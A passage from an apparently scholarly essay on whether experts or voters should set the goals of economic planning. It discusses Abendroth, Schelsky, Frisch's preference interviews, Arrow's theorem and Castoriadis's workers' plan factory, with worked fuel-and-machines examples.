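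Fritz Sager tested versions of the three models on alcohol prevention in the Swiss cantons, which have wide powers in this field and use them very differently. He surveyed the cantons in writing and compared their policy designs and services. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policy designs, and cantons where either scientists or politicians had strong influence provided more services. Overall, the best results came where administrators dominated and had close links to scientists.

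This is some of the better evidence for the expert side, because it compares real governments dealing with the same problem. But Switzerland has only 26 cantons, and Sager measured policies and services, which are easier for administrators to produce than a fall in drinking. He also treated the pragmatist model as cooperation between politicians and administrators, and did not compare the influence of the general public, which Habermas wanted in the discussion. His results are therefore better evidence about how to run an agreed policy than about who should choose it.

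### Abendroth on where planners come from

Wolfgang Abendroth, a law professor at Marburg, thought the choice between experts and voters obscured a question of class. His essay "Planning and the Classless Society" appeared in Fromm's *Socialist Humanism* in 1965 and in Spanish as *La planificación y la sociedad sin clases* (1968). He had reason to distrust both state and party officials. The Nazi regime arrested him in 1937 for illegal opposition, and the Social Democratic Party expelled him in 1961 for supporting the socialist students' union.

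Abendroth began with Marx's observation that the joint-stock company separates owning a business from running it. Salaried managers take over, companies merge into trusts, and planning spreads from single factories to whole industries. Large companies therefore plan all the time, whatever their directors say about free enterprise. They come to accept state planning too, especially in a recession or in wartime, but the purpose of all this planning remains profit.

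In such a system, he argued, the planners come only from business management and its allies at the top of politics and the civil service. He pointed to the new European institutions, and to proposed emergency amendments to the West German constitution that would let the government suspend democratic rights and impose total planning. If he was right, giving power to "experts" means giving it to people one class has already selected. The right to reject a plan gives voters little if the same people draw up every alternative.

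Abendroth also thought this kind of planning had to be irrational, however good its methods. Planners can find the cheapest way to carry out a purpose, but competing companies share no purpose that could guide a whole economy. Public investments count as costs that reduce profits, so they come late or not at all. Automation would make this worse by requiring more planning while it took away jobs.

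Abendroth gives little evidence about recruitment. He could have counted planners or traced their careers, but he did neither. French planning offers him some support, since business leaders and senior officials did much of the work in its commissions. The Soviet Union is a deeper problem for his argument, because it had no capitalist managers to choose the planners. By his own account, Soviet power passed from the councils to the party, then to a new bureaucracy, and finally to a single dictator who forced the plans through by terror. Changing who owned the factories did not give workers control over the planners. Abendroth replied that the Soviet bureaucracy had never become a new class and, far too optimistically, that by the mid-1950s the way was open to freedom and social democracy.

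Abendroth answered that the "associated producers", the people who do the work, should together set the direction of the plan. He knew that exhausted and poorly trained workers could not do this, so a plan for a classless society would aim to shorten the working day, lengthen schooling and holidays, and lower the retirement age. People would then have the time and ability to help prepare and administer production. The gap between planner and worker would narrow as more workers learned to plan. He thought Yugoslavia had made some progress because its workforce was better educated than the Soviet one had been, so it could draw more workers into decentralised planning.

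An educated workforce can understand the plan, but it also needs some way to remove the planners. Abendroth believed that full planning could work under a parliamentary constitution if governments could protect themselves against a dictatorial or fascist overthrow. Allende's government in Chile failed to do so in 1973. Abendroth also admitted that socialists had not finished working out the theory for industrial democracies, and he did not say how a parliament should supervise a planning office day to day.

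In the essay, Abendroth criticised Habermas at length, though he had supported Habermas's qualification for a professorship at Marburg. He accepted much of Habermas's account of how irrational and alienating the system was, but accused him of treating West German prosperity as permanent. The crash of 1929 had destroyed a similar feeling of stability, and the crisis had helped to produce the Third Reich. The United States still had 5.9 per cent unemployment despite massive arms spending. In countries such as France, Belgium and Italy, he argued, higher wages had not ended class consciousness.

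Events over the next ten years supported part of this. Unemployment in West Germany passed one million in 1975, after more than a decade of near-full employment, and people no longer took economic growth for granted. But West German democracy survived the recession, so the political half of his warning did not come true there. The criticism still matters for the three models. People find it easier to discuss goals calmly when incomes are rising and nobody has to lose much than in a slump, when they have to discuss whose factory will close.

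### Whether agreement on facts settles goals

The political scientist Michael Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, replied to Schelsky most directly. He argued that even purely technical problems have no single best solution. Engineers usually find several, and the one they call best is often only the most profitable under existing conditions. Engineers can at least compare the efficiency of solutions by a common measure, such as the force a machine needs. People who disagree about values have no such measure, and as long as goods are scarce they will also disagree about how to share them. In Fromm's collection, the economist Paul Medow argued similarly that there are many optimal plans.

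Greven also noticed that Schelsky, who normally insisted on empirical research, never tested his main premise. Greven's own examples are weapons and road traffic. In his view, governments and interest groups shaped both, and nothing in the technology required a country to spend so much on private cars. Supersonic airliners are an even better example. In the 1960s, engineers in the United States, Britain and France knew much the same physics and could all design one, but their governments made opposite decisions. The American Congress cut off funding in 1971, partly because of the cost and the noise, while the British and French governments went ahead and built Concorde.

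Schelsky could answer that technology also changes what people want. Van Steenbergen mentions the planner Hasan Ozbekhan, who held that technical inventions create their own purposes and that "can" turns into "ought". This is partly right, because once a country has built its suburbs around the car, a vote against cars is barely possible. But building the suburbs was also a decision, and voters could still have chosen differently at that stage. This is a good reason to involve elected bodies early, before the investment has removed the alternatives.

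Facts rule out the plan with 60 units of each product, and they may show that one plan is worse than another in every respect that anyone cares about. But they rule out neither plan A nor plan B, and two economists who agree on every coefficient can still prefer different plans. Schelsky's argument therefore holds for eliminating some plans, but not for choosing between A and B.

Defenders of expert rule therefore have to weaken their claim a little. They can say that Schelsky was only describing a trend, and he did call his technical state a "model". That answers the charge that he was preaching technocracy, but his description still needs the evidence that Greven found missing. Hermann Lübbe, a philosopher who criticised the moralism of attacks on technical civilisation, cites the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's remark that doing everything technically possible is itself untechnical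 behaviour. This is a fair defence of engineers, since on this view good ones know when not to build, but it contradicts Schelsky, who thought that technical means forced people to use them.

A stronger defence does not rely on the claim about goals. Politicians who face an election in two years have little reason to pay for factories that will open in ten, so they might do better to set a goal in law and then leave the experts alone. West Germany did this with its central bank. A 1957 law required the Bundesbank to protect the currency and freed it from the government's instructions, while parliament kept the power to change the law. The arrangement worked fairly well because the bank had one main task and the public could see whether prices were rising. An economic plan has dozens of competing goals. If the law does not specify how to weigh them, the experts will have to decide, which again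 means choosing goals.

### Whether voters know enough

The expert side has strong evidence about voters' knowledge. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with American citizens, which found that only about 12 per cent judged parties and candidates by anything like a general political outlook. When interviewers asked the same policy questions again two years later, many people gave different answers, apparently because they had no settled view. The same people are unlikely to have had firm opinions about investment in machine tools.

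To vote between plans, people need to understand what each plan would mean for them, not the mathematics behind it. They know some relevant things better than the planners do, such as how cold their flats are. Experts are better at forecasting effects five or ten years away, though they are often wrong too. Voters can also judge only what the planners choose to show them. A planning office that presents a single plan with a hundred pages of tables keeps the public ignorant, and more schooling would not fix that.

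Discussion may help people judge better, but not automatically. Habermas (2006) reviewed the evidence that political deliberation can bring people closer to the truth, and concluded that public debate in a large society needs media that are independent of the powerful groups around them, and feedback between well-informed elites and a responsive public. These conditions are hard to meet. When one company owns the newspapers, or when people hear about a plan only after the government has signed it, Habermas's argument gives little reason to expect good judgement from public debate.

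Many people would like experts to have more power. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries about a system in which experts, instead of elected officials, decide what is best for the country. In the median country, 49 per cent called it a good way to govern. In a 2023 survey of 24 countries, not all of which were in the first, the figure was 58 per cent. Representative democracy got 78 per cent in the first survey and 77 per cent in the second, so evidently many people approve of both systems.

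The answers are hard to interpret because the question captures several feelings at once. Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani surveyed citizens in nine European democracies for *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* and separated belief in expertise from elitism and from hostility to party politics. Someone tired of quarrelling parties may choose "experts" without wanting to lose the vote. Pew also did not specify whether the experts would choose the goals or only the means. On Habermas's account, letting them choose the goals would be technocracy, while letting them choose only the means could be ordinary parliamentary government with good advisers.

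## Turning politicians' aims into the goals of a calculation

In the 1960s several economists hoped that elected politicians would choose the goals and leave only the means to experts. This would require somebody to turn a wish for warmer homes and more factories into an objective function.

Paul Medow (1965), who taught economics at Rutgers University, made the humanist case for this in *The Humanistic Ideals of the Enlightenment and Mathematical Economics*, his essay for Fromm's collection. He argued that shadow prices can show how scarce each resource is without a market, though economists had long held that only competitive markets can do this. But nobody can calculate shadow prices or a best plan, he argued, until people have fully agreed on what the economy is for, which aims come first, and what limits they want to add to the technical ones. He concluded that the technical limits allow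 as many optimal plans as there are political opinions about these matters.

Medow thought people put up with whatever the economy brings them partly because nobody tells them what else it could do. He wanted experts to calculate several plans for different political aims and show what people would give up under each, with a public debate before anyone chose. He admitted that planners had so far used the new methods most widely for military systems, so the methods alone did not guarantee humane results. He also admitted that nobody had yet explored how flexible a complex economy is.

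### Three best plans for one economy

The economy of fuel and machines is enough to prove Medow's point about the optimum. Suppose it has 275 hours of labour, and its factories can produce at most 100 units of machines in gross output. If f and m are the units of fuel and machines left for final use, and the figures count inputs as before, every plan has to satisfy two conditions:

2.83f + 3.17m ≤ 275 (hours of labour)

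0.67f + 1.33m ≤ 100 (gross output of machines)

Three parties now give the computer different weights for a unit of each product.

| Weights on fuel and machines | Fuel for final use | Machines for final use | Shadow price of an hour of labour | Shadow price of machine capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 97 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 2.25 |

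The results are easy to check by hand, because a linear calculation always has a best plan at a corner of the feasible range, and only these three corners are worth considering. In the order of the table, they score 97, 90 and 75 points with equal weights; 194, 240 and 225 with weights of 2 and 3; and 97, 210 and 225 with weights of 1 and 3.

The parties also disagree about what is scarce. Another machine factory is worth nothing to the first party, but one more unit of machine capacity is worth 1.3 points to the second. The third party's plan leaves 37.5 hours of labour idle, so extra workers would add nothing to it. An engineer therefore can't say whether the country should expand its machine factories without knowing whose weights to use.

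Medow did not mention that no pair of weights in this example makes the computer pick out plan A, a sensible compromise with 60 units of fuel and 30 of machines. This is true even after planners have used the spare ten hours to add some fuel. If the weight on machines is less than about 1.12 times the weight on fuel, the computer recommends fuel alone. If it is more than twice the weight on fuel, the computer recommends machines alone. Anywhere in between, it recommends 30 units of fuel and 60 of machines. To get a plan like A, politicians would have to set a minimum for each product, or say how much less they value another unit of fuel once homes are fairly warm.

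They can't avoid the problem by naming a growth rate either, because many patterns of production and investment give the same rate. Ragnar Frisch, the Norwegian economist on whom Medow relied most, warned against this popular shortcut at a conference in the Vatican in October 1963.

### How Frisch would have interviewed a minister

Frisch, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics with Jan Tinbergen in 1969, wanted to obtain what he called a preference function, an objective function that expresses what the people in power want. He outlined the procedure in his Nobel lecture, *From Utopian Theory to Practical Applications* (1970), and gave more detail in *Cooperation between politicians and econometricians on the formalization of political preferences*, which the Federation of Swedish Industries published in 1971. He also explained it in a lecture with the same title that June.

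First, without the politicians, an econometrician (an economist who works with statistics and mathematical models) roughly sketches the function from what is generally known about the party or the country. The function should mostly cover things that ordinary people can judge without training, such as unemployment, because Frisch wanted to compare the expert's preferences with the common man's. The econometrician sets a better and a worse limit for each of these things.

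The interviews come next. Suppose the limits are 30 and 90 units for fuel, and 30 and 60 for machines. The econometrician asks a member of parliament to choose between two packages, one with 90 units of fuel and 30 of machines, the other with 30 of fuel and 60 of machines. She takes the first. The econometrician then changes only the fuel in that package. At 30 units she would obviously switch to the other package, so the next question uses the midpoint, 60. This is the choice between plan A and plan B, and she takes B. The next question uses 75, the midpoint between 60 and 90, and she can't decide. To her, 45 extra units of fuel are worth as much as 30 extra units of machines, so the weights are 2 for fuel and 3 for machines.

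The country could not produce 75 units of fuel and 30 of machines, since that would take over 300 hours of labour. This did not matter to Frisch, who told politicians to answer in the "Santa Claus" sense, as if someone were offering them either package as a gift. If they thought about the policies needed to produce a package, their answers would mix up what they wanted with what they believed possible. He also noticed that people take longer to answer when they are nearly indifferent, and suggested timing them with a stopwatch.

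The econometrician need not ask about every pair of goals. Someone who has compared fuel with machines, and machines with housing, has implicitly compared fuel with housing. Five goals make ten pairs, but four well-chosen pairs are enough, and Frisch's formula gives 125 ways to choose them. The econometrician can then use a fifth pair to check the answers.

In the last step, the computer finds the plan that scores highest on the function, and the econometrician takes it to the politicians. In a passage of his Nobel lecture that Mises Wire quotes, Frisch imagined that they might say, "No, this was not really what we wanted." The econometrician then works out which weights must have been wrong, runs the calculation again and comes back. They repeat this until the politicians are satisfied or the econometrician has to tell them politely that they can't have everything at once.

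Frisch hoped that each party would go through this and publicly admit what its demands implied. Parliament would then negotiate a common preference function and spend most of its time on that and its consequences. He called the usual voting on one measure after another "prehistoric".

The procedure is not inherently democratic, however. Frisch said the function belongs to whoever decides, whether a parliament or "a junta of powerful men". He had tried out his questions in conversations with Nehru of India and Nasser of Egypt. Mises Wire, which takes a free-market view, doubts that his approach would protect society from arbitrary measures. It would not, because it only makes the calculation reflect the rulers' goals more accurately. That helps voters if they can remove the rulers, but it may harm people who have no such power.

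### The trial of October 1970 and the Norwegian record

Frisch reported one trial in some detail. In October 1970 he interviewed a high-ranking civil servant in the Norwegian finance ministry about the goals for the following year. The official listed 17 things that mattered, and they picked five for the interview:

| Goal | Better limit | Worse limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unemployed | 10,000 | 23,000 |
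| Growth of national product | 6% | 2% |
| Index of regional inequality in incomes | 0% | 40% |
| Rise in consumer prices | 2% | 7% |
| Trade deficit in goods, in kroner | 3 billion | 11 billion |

The official's answers were fairly consistent. Frisch worked out the official's trade-off between unemployment and regional inequality both from a direct comparison and by way of economic growth. The results were 0.675 and about 0.72, which is close for so few questions.

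Another answer looked absurd. The official seemed willing to give up a whole percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner. Frisch traced this to the questions. He had assumed that each goal kept the same weight over its whole range, but at the point where the official could not decide, the country had a huge trade deficit. This worried the official so much that almost any improvement seemed worth the lost growth. With a smaller deficit, the answer would probably have been quite different.

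The trial shows that a patient interviewer can get usable numbers from one cooperative person. But that person was a civil servant, and Frisch did not describe a plan calculated from the answers or any politician's reaction to it. The hardest parts of the procedure, revising the plan and agreeing on a common function, remained untested.

Norwegian planners never adopted Frisch's preference interviews. Petter Jakob Bjerve, who directed the national statistics office for about three decades, reports in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway* (1995) that the work on preference functions "remained academic", apart from clarifying what people meant by "goals" and "targets". He adds that the government did not use any of Frisch's large models directly to design policy, because Frisch had guessed much of the data. The failure is therefore weak evidence against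 the interviews themselves, since a minister has little reason to spend days refining her preferences for a model whose data she doesn't trust.

The government used a more modest model called MODIS, which the statistics office built. Officials first used it to help prepare the national budget for 1961. They entered figures for exports, investment and public consumption, and the computer worked out most of national production, imports and much of private consumption. Other ministries then checked whether the results looked reasonable. MODIS had no objective function, so ministers could look at the results and decide whether they liked them without stating how much weight they gave each aim.

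Frisch had done something similar in his lectures in the autumn of 1949, using what he called "repercussion games", according to the University of Oslo's *memoranda and others*. He and his assistants wrote down the policies of an imagined Labour, Conservative or Liberal government and used a model to trace the consequences. This needed no interviews, and anyone could compare the results.

Frisch influenced policy most through his students. Bjerve counts 13 economists who became cabinet ministers, seven of them ministers of finance, and by the end of 1962 economists held four of the seven top posts in the finance ministry. Frisch had wanted politicians and econometricians to talk to each other, and in Norway they were increasingly the same people. This helped ministers understand the models, but it did not help voters see the goals behind them.

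The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, an architect of Indian planning, thought the benefits in his country were indirect too. He said at the Vatican conference that ten years of such work had made individuals and groups there more sophisticated in their outlook. He also warned that poorer countries might imitate the methods superficially because they were fashionable and had the prestige of richer countries.

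### Why politicians might refuse to answer

A party leader can promise tenants more fuel and machine builders more orders, and keep both groups happy for a while. Once she has said that 45 units of fuel are worth 30 units of machines, each group can work out how much she would take from it to benefit the other. Frisch thought this openness was the whole benefit of interviewing politicians about such trade-offs, but she can avoid it by declining the interview.

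In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), the record of the Vatican conference, Robert Dorfman of Harvard suggested inferring the weights officials give to different aims from their past decisions. If officials approve a project that costs a dollar and raises the income of a poor group by 75 cents, they value a dollar in that group's hands at $1.33 or more. Legislative and administrative records hold many such decisions, so the method needs no one's cooperation. But the records also contain mistakes and favours to powerful districts, and an econometrician who takes them as goals will build these into the next plan.

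Vague aims can also make agreement easier. In the fuel and machines economy, a party that values machines at 1.2 times fuel and one that values them at 1.9 times fuel both want the plan with 30 and 60, so they can vote for it immediately. If parliament had to agree on the weights first, as Frisch wished, they would spend months arguing over a difference that did not affect their choice. The difference would matter if the country later built more machine factories, but they could debate it then. Parliament may therefore do better to look at calculated plans than to negotiate an objective function.

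### Whether a parliament has one set of preferences

Maurice Allais, a French economist who favoured markets, told Frisch at the Vatican that there were ten million or a hundred million preference functions, not one, and that everybody called "just" whatever served their own interest. He preferred to give each region, city and public agency some purchasing power and let it decide for itself.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved a related theorem in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He showed that when a group has at least three plans to rank, no rule for combining its members' rankings into one can meet four conditions. The rule must give a consistent ranking however the members rank the plans. If every member prefers one plan to another, the rule must rank that plan higher. The group's ranking of two plans must depend only on how members rank those two. No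 member may get their way regardless of the others.

With the weights in the table, the mixed plan of 30 and 60 beats each of the other plans by two votes to one, so voting produces a clear winner. But suppose the third party decides that 60 units of machines are too few to finish any of its factories. It still likes the machines plan best, but it now prefers the plan that favours heating homes to the mixed plan, which would leave its factories half-built.

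| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fuel only | Mixed | Machines only |
| Second | Mixed | Machines only | Fuel only |
| Third | Machines only | Fuel only | Mixed |

Fuel now beats the mixed plan by two votes to one, the mixed plan beats machines, and machines beat fuel. Whichever plan parliament adopts, a majority would prefer another. No objective function can express these majority preferences, because one that scored fuel above the mixed plan and the mixed plan above machines would also score fuel above machines, contrary to the majority's vote.

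Frisch answered that every country has some political authority that makes the final decisions, and that he took this authority as given, whatever its nature. He wanted its preferences, not those of society as a whole. This deals with Arrow's theorem if one person decides, but not if the authority is a parliament or a coalition. Frisch himself had found that ministers of agriculture, education and industry wanted different things.

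The interviews collect more information than Arrow allows, because they measure how much of one thing a party would give up for another. An econometrician could average the weights. If each party counts fuel as 1, the three weights on machines in the table are 1, 1.5 and 3. Their average is about 1.8, and the computer recommends the mixed plan. But the third party can easily respond by claiming a weight of 4 instead of 3, which raises the average to about 2.2 and makes the computer recommend machines alone. The econometrician can't tell from the interview whether the party was exaggerating.

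The Swedish statistician Herman Wold gave the best defence of Frisch at the Vatican. He said the aim was to spell out political differences and find workable compromises, and that nobody expected to discover a nation's true preferences. On this view Arrow's theorem is only a weak objection, since parliaments regularly reach compromises without a consistent ranking. But Frisch's function is then an aid to bargaining, and parliament has no reason to accept the computer's answer as the best plan.

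### Who writes the questions

Frisch's interviews also rely on politicians already having preferences to discover. His Norwegian colleague Trygve Haavelmo pointed out at the same conference that political groups often try to persuade people to care more about the distant future than they do now. Danilo Dolci, an Italian activist who worked on the development of western Sicily, went further in Fromm's collection, describing taking part in planning as the most complete way for people to educate themselves. People who learn this way may answer differently at the end than at the beginning. Frisch's last step allows for this by letting politicians change their minds when they see the plan, but the tenants and the machine builders take no part in it.

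The econometrician takes part in the conversation with politicians and has a lot of influence on it. Frisch recommended arranging the questions so that the expert gets the necessary information "perhaps without the politicians even being aware of it". He probably meant only that the conversation should feel natural. Still, the expert helps to choose five goals out of 17, sets the limits and assumes a mathematical form. The trade deficit in the 1970 trial shows how much these choices can matter.

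Franklin Fisher, an American econometrician, raised a subtler problem with asking policy makers to react to shadow prices. At a corner of the feasible range, more than one set of prices can be correct. In the mixed plan, giving up one unit of machines frees enough labour for about 1.12 more units of fuel, but adding one unit reduces fuel output by 2 units. An adviser who wants more machines can mention only the first figure, which understates how much fuel would be lost. Fisher proposed asking questions that cover the whole range.

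A consistency check like the one Frisch used will catch careless answers but not slanted questions, and honest intentions won't reliably prevent those either. Frisch taught his students to keep science strictly apart from value judgements, yet Bjerve writes that he did not always manage it himself when he campaigned against Norwegian membership of the European Economic Community. Publishing the questions would help, and so would a second econometrician working for the opposition. Frisch proposed something similar in the early 1950s, when he suggested that the parties, each with its own economic advisers, should meet around a model before parliament settled any important economic question. Bjerve calls the idea "rather unrealistic", but it would have given each party an adviser who could object to the questions.

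## Workers' assemblies choosing among calculated plans

Frisch's interviews let ministers help set the goals, but tenants and machine builders had to wait for the plan. In *On the Content of Socialism*, Cornelius Castoriadis (1957) had already proposed almost the opposite arrangement, in which workers would ask the questions and a computing office would work out the answers without deciding anything.

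Castoriadis was a Greek-born philosopher in Paris who earned his living as an economist at the organisation that became the OECD. He wrote the essay under a pseudonym for *Socialisme ou Barbarie*, the journal of a small anti-Stalinist group, some months after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian workers' councils of 1956. A London group called Solidarity published an English version in 1972.

He wanted workers' councils to run every enterprise. A firm of 5,000 to 10,000 people might elect 30 to 50 delegates, who would keep their ordinary jobs and meet on one or two half-days a week. A general assembly of everyone at the firm would meet for a day or two each month and could reject anything the council decided.

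### The plan factory

Castoriadis called the computing office the "plan factory" because it would mass-produce plans and have the same standing as any other enterprise. Its computer would store the technical coefficients, the capacity of each industry, and a second set of coefficients showing how much new equipment each industry needs to raise its capacity. Once the existing steel mills are full, for example, producing more steel requires another mill as well as more coal. He thought the computers of 1957 could handle about 100 industries, though an exact plan would need a few thousand. Banks and insurance companies already used similar methods, so their staff could run the first plan factory.

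Planning would start with discussions in the general assemblies, and the councils would then propose what their enterprises could produce. Suppose that in the economy of fuel and machines, the fuel workers offer to produce 105 units and the machine workers 70. The computer would calculate that industry uses most of the machines, leaving only 21 units for final use. If the country wants 30, the two offers are incompatible, and the plan factory would send them back with the possible remedies. The machine workers could raise their output to 80 units, which gives plan A, with 60 units of fuel and 30 of machines for final use. Or the fuel workers could cut their output to 82.5 units, which leaves 45 units of fuel and 30 of machines and takes 222.5 hours of labour instead of plan A's 265.

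The assemblies would then discuss the workable plans and could make counterproposals, which would go through the same calculation. In the end they would vote by simple majority. Every plan that came before them would have to state five things:

1. what each industry, and as far as possible each enterprise, would have to produce;
2. how much work everybody would have to do;
3. how much people could consume at the start;
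4. how much would go to public consumption and to investment;
5. how fast consumption would grow later.

After the vote, the plan factory would update the figures and tell the central assembly of councils when a target might need changing. Castoriadis expected it to do this daily. He joked that if the Soviet Union had really fulfilled its plans to 101 per cent year after year, nobody there could have had a new idea.

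Under his proposal, the assemblies would decide how much people could consume in total, and shoppers would decide what to buy. Nobody can know everybody's tastes, he argued, so a vote on a complete list of goods could never be informed. It would also let a majority bully a minority for no benefit. If 40 per cent of people want some product, the other 60 per cent seldom lose anything by letting them have it. When stocks ran low, the price would rise for a time, and factories would make more until it fell back to normal. Wages would be equal, so everyone would have equal influence on the market. Cottrell and Cockshott's later scheme for consumer goods works in much the same way.

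### The choice between consumption and investment

The assemblies would vote mainly on how long people should work and how much of the product to invest. Castoriadis held that no mathematical formula could settle how much to invest, although the plan factory could calculate the consequences of each choice.

Suppose that four units of new equipment add one unit to yearly output, and that equipment never wears out. A country that starts with an output of 100 units and invests 8 per cent of its output every year grows by 2 per cent a year and has 92 units to consume in the first year. If it invests 20 per cent instead, it grows by 5 per cent a year but has only 80 units to consume in the first year. The second plan provides less consumption in each of the first five years and more in every year after that. Total consumption over the first ten years is almost identical, at about 1,007 units under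 the first plan and 1,006 under the second. A worker of 63 and a worker of 20 could both understand these figures and still vote differently. An economist could give later years a lower weight and have the computer select the plan with the higher weighted total, but the choice of weight would determine which worker's preference prevailed.

Castoriadis exaggerated when he wrote that investing 90 per cent of the product was no less rational than investing nothing, since people would starve at 90 per cent. His argument does hold for the plans a country could tolerate, which differ enough that someone has to choose among them.

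His second argument would apply even if someone found the right formula. He argued that people who had no part in a decision would become one more predictable quantity in the plan. They would have little reason to carry it out willingly, and the plan would fail without their effort. He stated this confidently but gave little evidence for it.

On both grounds he rejected an "enlightened" bureaucracy, even one under workers' control. He also rejected what Solidarity's version calls "some electronic super-computer". That version compares the hope for such a machine to the automatic pilot of a jet. The comparison is apt, because an automatic pilot flies well but somebody has to set its destination. He thought an assembly of technicians would be no better, because each would be an authority in only one field and none could judge a question that involved all of them. This argument is a fair reply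 to Schelsky's claim, made four years later, that fully informed experts would converge on one answer.

The vote on growth would also settle some technical questions. Castoriadis wanted the plan factory to compare a coal-fired power station with a hydroelectric dam using an interest rate equal to the economy's growth rate. A dam costs a lot to build and little to run, so a low interest rate favours it. Assemblies that voted for slower growth might therefore get more dams. The five disclosures would show them the dams but not the reason the plan included them.

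### What happens before the vote

Castoriadis knew that workers could not read thousands of coefficients, so he wanted the plan factory to reduce them to a few easily grasped propositions without distorting anything. But an economy has far more workable plans than a ballot can hold, and whoever chooses which ones appear on it also influences the result.

If the plan factory offers only plan A and its opposite, plan B, nobody can vote for 45 units of each product, which would take 270 of the country's 275 hours of labour and might well be the most popular plan. The assemblies could ask for it, but only if somebody in them suspected that it was possible. The staff need not be dishonest to leave it out, since they may simply think that two clear options are enough. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), a proposal to simulate citizens' assemblies on a computer, treats the selection and presentation of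 issues as a separate stage from the decision. Castoriadis left this stage to the technicians, as if it were part of the calculation.

He complained that modern political leaders merely pick between the opinions of technical departments over which they have very little control. His own assemblies could end up in the same position with the plan factory.

The vote itself has a gap as well, because a simple majority works only when there are two plans. Suppose that the assemblies have three:

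| Plan | Fuel for final use | Machines for final use | Hours of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 265 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 275 |
| C | 45 | 30 | 222.5 |

Three blocs of equal size rank them differently. The first wants as many goods as possible and prefers fuel where the totals are equal, so it ranks them A-B-C. The second wants new factories most and prefers time off to extra fuel, so it ranks them B-C-A. The third wants shorter hours above all and ranks them C-A-B.

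If everyone votes on all three plans at once, each plan gets a third of the votes. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second also produces a tie. So the assemblies vote on two plans first, then vote between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

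Each of these votes ends two to one, and the plan left out of the first round always wins. The chair who draws up the timetable can therefore choose the country's plan without casting a vote or changing any figures. Blocs that know the timetable can vote tactically. When A meets B first, the first bloc can see that C, its least favourite, will beat A in the second round. If it votes for B instead, B wins both rounds. Such tactical voting changes which plan wins under a given timetable, but the timetable still decides the result.

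This is the kind of circular majority behind Arrow's theorem, and it need not happen often. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that it cannot happen if the options lie along a single line and each voter likes a plan less the further it is from that voter's favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other plan. A vote on the share of investment alone would often meet these conditions. Castoriadis's plans combine investment with working hours and public consumption, so a circular majority is possible again. The assemblies could vote first on hours and then on how to divide the product, which would usually give a clear result, although somebody would still have to decide which question came first.

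He also left it unclear how to add up the votes, since each enterprise holds its own assembly. If three enterprises have 100 workers each, and a plan wins 51 to 49 in two of them and gets no votes in the third, it has the support of two of the three assemblies but only 102 of the 300 workers.

### Castoriadis's safeguards

Most of Castoriadis's safeguards concern delegates. One or two thousand of them would form the central assembly in a country like France. They would keep working at their jobs and report back about once a month, and their electors could recall them at any time. The assembly would choose a government of a few dozen members and could overturn its decisions. Sessions would be televised, and an armed population would be the last resort. Castoriadis did not think these measures guaranteed democracy. He thought they would let people exercise power, but that nothing could help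 if people no longer wanted to.

These are good protections against a delegate who breaks a promise. They do less to control the plan factory, because its workers would not stand for election. Castoriadis thought that specialists in public offices had no real power and that electing them made no more sense than electing electricians or doctors. But the plan factory's specialists would have real power, because they would decide which plans the assemblies could choose from.

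Solidarity predicted in its preface that some readers would call the scheme "technocratic", and replied that such critics forget who will be determining the coefficients. The reply is weaker than Solidarity thought, because under the essay's scheme the technical workers in each industry would provide the more precise coefficients. Solidarity also admitted that women who had to stay at home would be "grossly under-represented", since votes belonged mainly to workplaces.

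The design could be improved without changing its spirit if the plan factory published its coefficients and a second plan factory checked its work. Any large enough group of workers could also be allowed to put a plan on the ballot, and a lottery could decide the order of the votes. But these changes would help little if most workers stayed silent and let the specialists make the proposals. Whether that happens can be checked against the record of one country that had enough workers' councils.

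### Self-management in Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948 and introduced workers' councils by law two years later. *Democracy without empowerment* calls this the world's largest experiment in replacing owners and state officials with workers who ran their own firms. Some of those firms used computers, including the manufacturer Rade Končar, which had IBM machines according to Lütticken's *Plan and Council* (2023). But the firms sold their goods on markets, increasingly after a 1965 reform, and no plan factory sent the assemblies a set of national plans to choose from. Yugoslavia therefore tested only the councils in Castoriadis's design.

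Western supporters of workers' councils doubted that Yugoslavia had tested even the councils themselves. Lütticken reports their objection that the Yugoslav councils existed only because the state and party bureaucracy allowed them to. Solidarity dismissed the country in one sentence as a case of workers' management run from above.

The best-known critics inside Yugoslavia wrote for *Praxis*, a philosophical journal from Zagreb whose advisory council included Fromm, Habermas, Lefebvre and Marcuse. In August 1967 its circle held a summer school on the island of Korčula, with symposia on freedom and planning and on bureaucracy and technocracy. Rudi Supek, one of the journal's two chief editors, opened it by attacking the technocratic belief that instruments and procedures can build a society without living communication between people, and said that a press monopoly in Croatia made normal communication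 impossible. The philosopher Predrag Vranicki wanted to end the monopoly over the mass media and let party members defend minority views in public. A free press would matter in any vote between plans, because workers who can't publish an objection would struggle to persuade other assemblies to share it.

Svetozar Stojanović, a philosopher in Belgrade, gave the most searching account of what had gone wrong. He wrote that small "oligarchic groups" controlled many self-managing collectives. Managers also reduced self-management to an empty form, but he left this to a footnote because so many people had already written about it. He was more interested in a fault that would remain even if workers controlled their firm. For example, one enterprise spent much of its income on modernising one section of its plant. The section then declared itself independent, as self-management allowed, and refused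 to help pay for the others. Stojanović also asked how much freedom society should give a few dozen workers in a highly automated plant that everyone else had paid for. An unemployed skilled worker could not replace an unskilled member of such a group, so for him "social ownership" meant very little.

Stojanović concluded that isolated councils behave like "collective capitalists", and that a state leadership can easily manipulate them because they have no common organisation. He wanted them to form associations from below, up to the level of the whole society, and to combine planning with a market. He also wanted to keep experts, and complained that some collectives confused self-management with running everything themselves from day to day and would not even consider modern management methods. Castoriadis would have agreed about the associations, but he was less worried about the experts,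 since he expected most technicians to side with the workers or at least adapt.

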